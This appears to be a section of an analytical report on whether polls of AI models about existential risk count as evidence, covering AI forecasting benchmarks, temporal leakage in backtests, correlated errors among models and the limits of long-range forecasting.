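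Models may also pick up other models' self-descriptions. In Opper's *Putting aside discussion or debate about what "wanting" means for AI*, a poll of 36 models, GLM 5.2 answered that it most wants to understand the universe, a drive "rooted in xAI's mission". The Chinese company Zhipu makes GLM, and xAI makes Grok. Either the page shows the wrong model's answer, or GLM learned from text that Grok wrote. Fiction could have a similar influence. TechRadar's *‘Help, don’t dominate’* notes that Anthropic has investigated whether stories about rebellious machines affect how models behave.

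Researchers can no longer find a large group of models without this exposure. Only about 2% of the models in Kauk's sample were released before June 2024, and the results of the 2023 survey were public by then. Using the survey's exact wording also makes recall easier, because a model trained on the paper has the question and its answers together in its training data.

Future polls could at least estimate how much models repeat the published results of earlier polls. Researchers could ask a set of models twenty questions, publish the results for ten and keep the other ten private. They could then ask the next generation of models all twenty. Answers to both sets may change because the world and the models have changed. But if the new answers are closer to the earlier results for the published questions than for the private ones, the difference estimates how much the models are repeating the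 earlier poll. Researchers would have to keep the private questions off any service whose operator might train on users' prompts, and could use each one for this comparison only until someone published its results.

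## Forecasts scored against events, and whether agreement among models counts

AI systems have become very good at predicting events a few months ahead, and this is the best reason to listen to them about the future. People already consult forecasters with strong records on questions that nobody can yet answer, and if AI systems now match those forecasters, their opinions seem to deserve similar weight. But the systems with this record work quite differently from a model answering a poll, and the questions they were scored on are quite unlike the one about human extinction. A good record for one system also doesn't show how much agreement among many models adds.

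### The record in 2026

Metaculus is a website that scores people's forecasts once the outcomes are known. In September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the site's seasonal Cup, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The hundreds of entrants forecast things such as the price of Brent crude and whether a US state or EU country would restrict data centres. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that it took less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars to build.

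A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. It picks the bots by their results on other questions, so a lucky run on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. It also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The table shows each season's results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the professionals did better.

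| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 (May to August) | −0.3 |

The scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was less than 1% and was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

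That is a statistical tie, but the teams may not be equally good. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could be about six points better. Individual results still favour people slightly, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

Models' forecasting improved faster than expected. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions from 2024. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135, much better than earlier models but still worse than the experts. Lu extrapolated the trend linearly and expected models to match the experts before May 2027.

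A second benchmark, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. It compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services.

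### What a forecasting system adds to a model

Each model in Kauk's poll answered a single message without access to the web. The systems that compete with professionals do far more work on each question. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's bot tournament in spring 2026, runs several searches in parallel through news services and search engines, and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. It then forecasts several times and combines the results. This description comes from the bot's developer, via Metaculus, and nobody has shown which parts of the process make the bot accurate.

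Other systems add steps. Cassi AI's system, which ranked highest on ForecastBench in July, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and discards old or irrelevant material. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final number. Some developers have models from different companies debate the answer. The start-up Mantic gives its system paywalled data.

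AI forecasters' main advantage over people may be how much they can read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources and gave a probability of 7% within five minutes, for $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

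The extra work makes a large difference. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Preseen's system came third in the spring 2026 Cup, while a simpler Metaculus bot, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 some news articles and a single prompt, came 33rd. Metaculus has estimated that a well-built system improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

A model given no news does much worse. ForecastBench takes half its questions from prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability estimate. It runs its own basic models on these questions both with and without the market price in the prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, found that without the price these models scored 51.5 on an index where answering 50% every time scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored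 70.9 by simply repeating the price.

The basic models are the most similar to the models in a poll, and their record on market questions is close to worthless. The Metaculus Cup results come from a different kind of system, so they are not a good defence of a poll. A better prompt is unlikely to make the basic models as accurate as those systems, since rewording prompts did little for accuracy in the tests by Schoenegger and colleagues.

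### How old questions can flatter a model

Bots in a live tournament forecast events that haven't happened yet, so they can't know the outcomes. But researchers who want results quickly often have a model forecast past events as if from an earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how the outcome can leak into such a test.

The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher puts the question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can have a known answer in 2025 only if that answer is no. A model that knows the date of the test can infer the answer without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set and at least 10% of those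 in another.

Search engines can also leak later information, even when researchers restrict the dates. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned prominent results about US politics, although that date had no special political meaning until the Capitol riot of 2021. Some pages carry the wrong date or have changed since publication, and current search engines rank old pages using information about what later turned out to matter.

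A model's official training cutoff doesn't reliably mark where its knowledge ends. GPT-4o's was October 2023, but when a system prompt told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. The researchers can't be sure that the model had seen data from after its official cutoff, because newspapers in October were already discussing a possible meeting and the model could have guessed the date.

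A small leak can improve a score a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a pull from the honest forecast, h, towards the outcome, y:

p = (1 − w)h + wy

Here w is the strength of the pull, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a memorised answer. The error of the new forecast is (1 − w) times the error without the leak, so the squared error is (1 − w)² times as large. Suppose a model without the leak would give 40% to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.36. A leak with w = 0.5 moves the forecast to 70% and cuts the squared error by three quarters, to 0.09.

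Leaks are also hard to detect. The standard check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and treats better scores on the older events as a sign of memorisation. Zhang and Stadie applied this check to five leading models using only events from after their cutoffs, which the models could not have memorised. Four of the five still failed, because a model knows more about the months just after its training than about later ones. They propose looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. With these methods they found only one clear sign of leakage in current models, so the problem may be smaller than many feared. Paleka and colleagues also say they have no proof that better tests would lower the published scores.

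Live questions prevent these leaks, but a system can still copy other people's forecasts. On ForecastBench, GPT-4.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts, and 442 were demonstrably less accurate than the price the forecaster had seen. After allowing for the number of tests, none was demonstrably more accurate, not even those of the superforecasters, who had also seen prices. A accurate forecast copied from a good price doesn't show that the system could forecast well where no market exists, and no market offers a useful price for human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

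Leaderboards also reward bold bets. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2024 answering many questions about US politics in 2025, most of which depend on who wins the presidential election. If the election is 50–50 and the forecaster treats it as settled, they have an even chance of scoring very well or very badly. Among hundreds of entrants, one who guessed right will probably finish above those who gave their honest probabilities. First place in a Cup is therefore weaker evidence of skill than the even score between two teams over a whole season.

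### How many opinions 241 models amount to

Averaging forecasts works well when the forecasters make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel. If they all make the same mistake, the average contains it in full. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how similar models' mistakes are by giving 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025 to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received the question and some background and replied with a number, without search or written reasoning.

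Spiro defined the error on each question as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and those of the other two pairs at about 0.75, for an average of 0.77. Removing the questions whose answers the models had probably memorised left the average almost unchanged, at 0.78.

The correlation determines how much independent information a group of forecasts contains. Suppose n forecasts have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is:

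σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent forecasts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective sample size*:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to work by Kish in 1965. For Spiro's three models it gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18. If the same correlation held for all 241 models in Kauk's poll, they would count as 241/(1 + 240 × 0.77), or 1.30. As n grows, the effective size approaches 1/r and can never exceed it, so further models add almost nothing. (Spiro gives 1.3 for the three models, but by this formula 1.3 is the limit for any number of them.)

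| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 241 forecasters | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The figure of 1.3 for the poll uses a correlation taken from three older models answering questions about ordinary events, whereas Kauk polled 241 models about an event without precedent. Many of the 241 are versions of one another, which would raise the correlation, but others are small and erratic, which would lower it.

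The correlation also includes luck. If an event really has a 30% chance of happening, two perfect forecasters would both say 30%, and both would be off by the same amount whether or not it happened, because outcomes are scored as 0 or 1. Over many such questions their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1, although neither had made a mistake. So the 0.77 reflects both errors of judgement that the models share and chance that no forecaster could have foreseen.

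Spiro's figures allow a rough correction for chance. The variance of the models' errors averaged about 0.16, and a typical pair of models shared 77% of that, or 0.125. The human crowd on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. If chance alone would give a well-informed forecaster roughly that score, subtracting it from both variances leaves 0.04 shared out of 0.08, a correlation of about 0.5. The 241 models would then count as about two independent opinions instead of 1.3, still a tiny fraction of their number.

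The same problem affects the comparison with people. Spiro cites earlier research in which the errors of people in a crowd had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but didn't measure individual human forecasters on these 568 questions. People answering these questions would have shared the same luck, so their errors would probably have been more correlated than that.

There is little newer evidence. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites two 2025 studies in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors, which suggests the problem is getting worse. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested combinations of models on 113 Metaculus questions and found that the best combinations used accurate forecasters that differed from one another. Nobody appears to have published a figure like Spiro's for the models of late 2026.

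In Metaculus's tournaments, the gains from combining bots ran out quickly. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, compared with −0.3 for the top ten. Much of that drop comes from adding weak forecasters rather than from correlation among the bots, but a poll that gives every model one vote has both problems.

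The close agreement in Kauk's poll can therefore give a false sense of precision. The models' estimates had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so treating them as independent gives a standard error of 4.6/√241, or 0.3 points. But an error that all the models share doesn't show up in the spread between them, and polling more models wouldn't reduce it. If the models' errors have correlation r, the variance of the shared error is r/(1 − r) times the variance between models. At r = 0.5 the shared error would typically be 4.6 points, the same as the spread, and at r = 0.77 it would be 8.4 points.

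Spiro's results for technology questions show what a shared error can look like. The three models' forecasts on these questions were on average 25 percentage points too high, the largest bias in any of the five categories Spiro compared. Before ChatGPT's release, the human crowd's forecasts had been too high by the same amount, and Spiro concludes that the models inherited the bias from human writing. That may be right, but there were only 24 technology questions, and only 16 resolved before ChatGPT's release. If a few of those events failed to happen by chance, the people and the models would all look biased in the same direction.

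Those 24 questions do not justify subtracting 25 points, or any other amount, from a model's estimate of AI risk. On questions about AI, good forecasters have recently tended to give estimates that were too low.

### From four months to the fate of humanity

The Metaculus questions resolve within months, and events further ahead are harder to forecast. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. A forecaster at Mantic thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander mentions a study of forecasts over 25 years, but all its forecasters were human.

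Long-range forecasts also give developers no feedback in time to be useful. Developers improve their systems by running them on past questions, changing the instructions or the data, and keeping what works. If a system's short-term forecasts are too confident, its developers will notice within a season and can adjust it. They can't do this for forecasts about the end of the century, so a system might be badly miscalibrated on such questions while its score on everything else keeps rising.

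Good forecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened, then adjust for what is different this time. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells models to put extra weight on things staying as they are, because the world mostly changes slowly. This approach works for elections and company filings. But a technology that might surpass human abilities has no obvious set of past cases to count, and a forecaster who assumes that things will stay the same has already answered most of the question.

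Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. In July, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%. Events with a 5% or 15% chance sometimes happen, and because AI's abilities tend to rise together, several years of misses may be one mistake counted many times. Still, of the forecasts that have resolved, these are the closest to questions about AI's long-run effects, and the usual methods have looked weakest here.

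The questions also differ. A tournament question comes with detailed rules for deciding what happened, though its wording can still matter. The superforecaster who gave a range for Alexander's question about colds did so because the question was ambiguous. Kauk's question has no deadline, and people could argue for decades over whether humanity had been "severely disempowered".

A forecast of disaster may change what people do. Suppose a widely believed forecast puts the risk at 30%, governments respond with strict controls, and no catastrophe follows. The forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right about what would have happened without the controls. A Metaculus question about oil prices hardly has this problem, because the price doesn't depend much on what a bot predicts.

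A partial remedy is to ask for *conditional forecasts*, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments do nothing and how likely it is if they impose controls. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead people who are deciding what to do. If governments impose controls only after a frightening accident, catastrophe might be *more* likely when there are controls, even though the controls reduce the risk. The institute is using a computer strategy game to study whether models can tell this kind of correlation from causation, because researchers can replay the game from a saved position with one thing changed.

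### The same limits in human experts

Someone who trusts models might reply that human experts have all these problems too. No expert has a record of predicting extinctions or gets feedback on a forecast for 2100. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argued, before AI systems were competitive at forecasting, that even excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave dates decades apart depending on the form of the question.

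The reply is mostly right, and it rules out the common double standard of dismissing a model's 10% as untestable and then quoting the researchers' 5% as a finding. But it only lowers the standing of human estimates, without raising that of the models' estimates. Neither has been tested on questions like these, and that shared lack of testing is no reason to trust either.

According to Alexander, AI experts, including many safety advocates, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters did, so knowledge of the subject may matter more here than general forecasting skill. Models are trained on much of what those experts wrote, but not on what they know from unpublished work. The models' agreement also hides how uncertain the question is, which the wide disagreement among the surveyed researchers at least shows. And because a model's estimate probably derives in part from published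 human ones, it adds little for a reader who already knows the expert survey.

Most people probably trust AI forecasts selectively. Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the US and China are to agree a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. The systems gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are putting money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at. He admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time their forecasts conflicted with one of his beliefs. He may still be right, but his decision would be more convincing if he had said beforehand which questions he would trust the systems on.

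### What would make a model's opinion count as evidence

An opinion is evidence about a risk to the extent that it would change if the risk were different. Suppose someone thinks a high risk and a low risk are equally likely, and that a typical model would answer "about 10%" with probability 0.8 if the risk were high and 0.7 if it were low. Hearing that answer multiplies the odds of high risk by 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, which raises its probability from 50% to 53%. If the model would give the same answer either way because it has learned a published figure, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

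The ratio can be multiplied once for each agreeing model only if the models are independent. If all 241 are treated as independent, multiplying even odds by 1.14 for each model gives odds of about 90 trillion to one. If they are treated as only two independent models, the probability rises from 50% to 57%. The difference comes from an assumption about correlation, which is missing from headlines about polls.

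The most useful evidence would be a live record of forecasts about AI's abilities and effects, scored separately at three months, one year and several years to show how quickly accuracy falls. The record should come from the same system that gives the long-run forecast, with the same access to search. Its forecasts should be more accurate than the market price or the latest expert survey, since otherwise the system adds nothing to sources people already have. They should also barely change when someone rewords the question.

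Alexander's ideal test for very long-range forecasts is to remove all knowledge of modern events from a model and ask it to forecast from there. For example, a model that had read nothing written after 1930 could forecast the next fifty years, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately instead of waiting decades. However, there may not be enough old text to train a model as capable as today's, and a single modern document in the training data would spoil the test.

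A model can also give people an argument they can check themselves, which is more useful than a number. The argument might describe a way that AI could cause a catastrophe, or give a reason why a feared one is unlikely. A sound argument deserves full weight even if only one model offers it and that model has a poor forecasting record.
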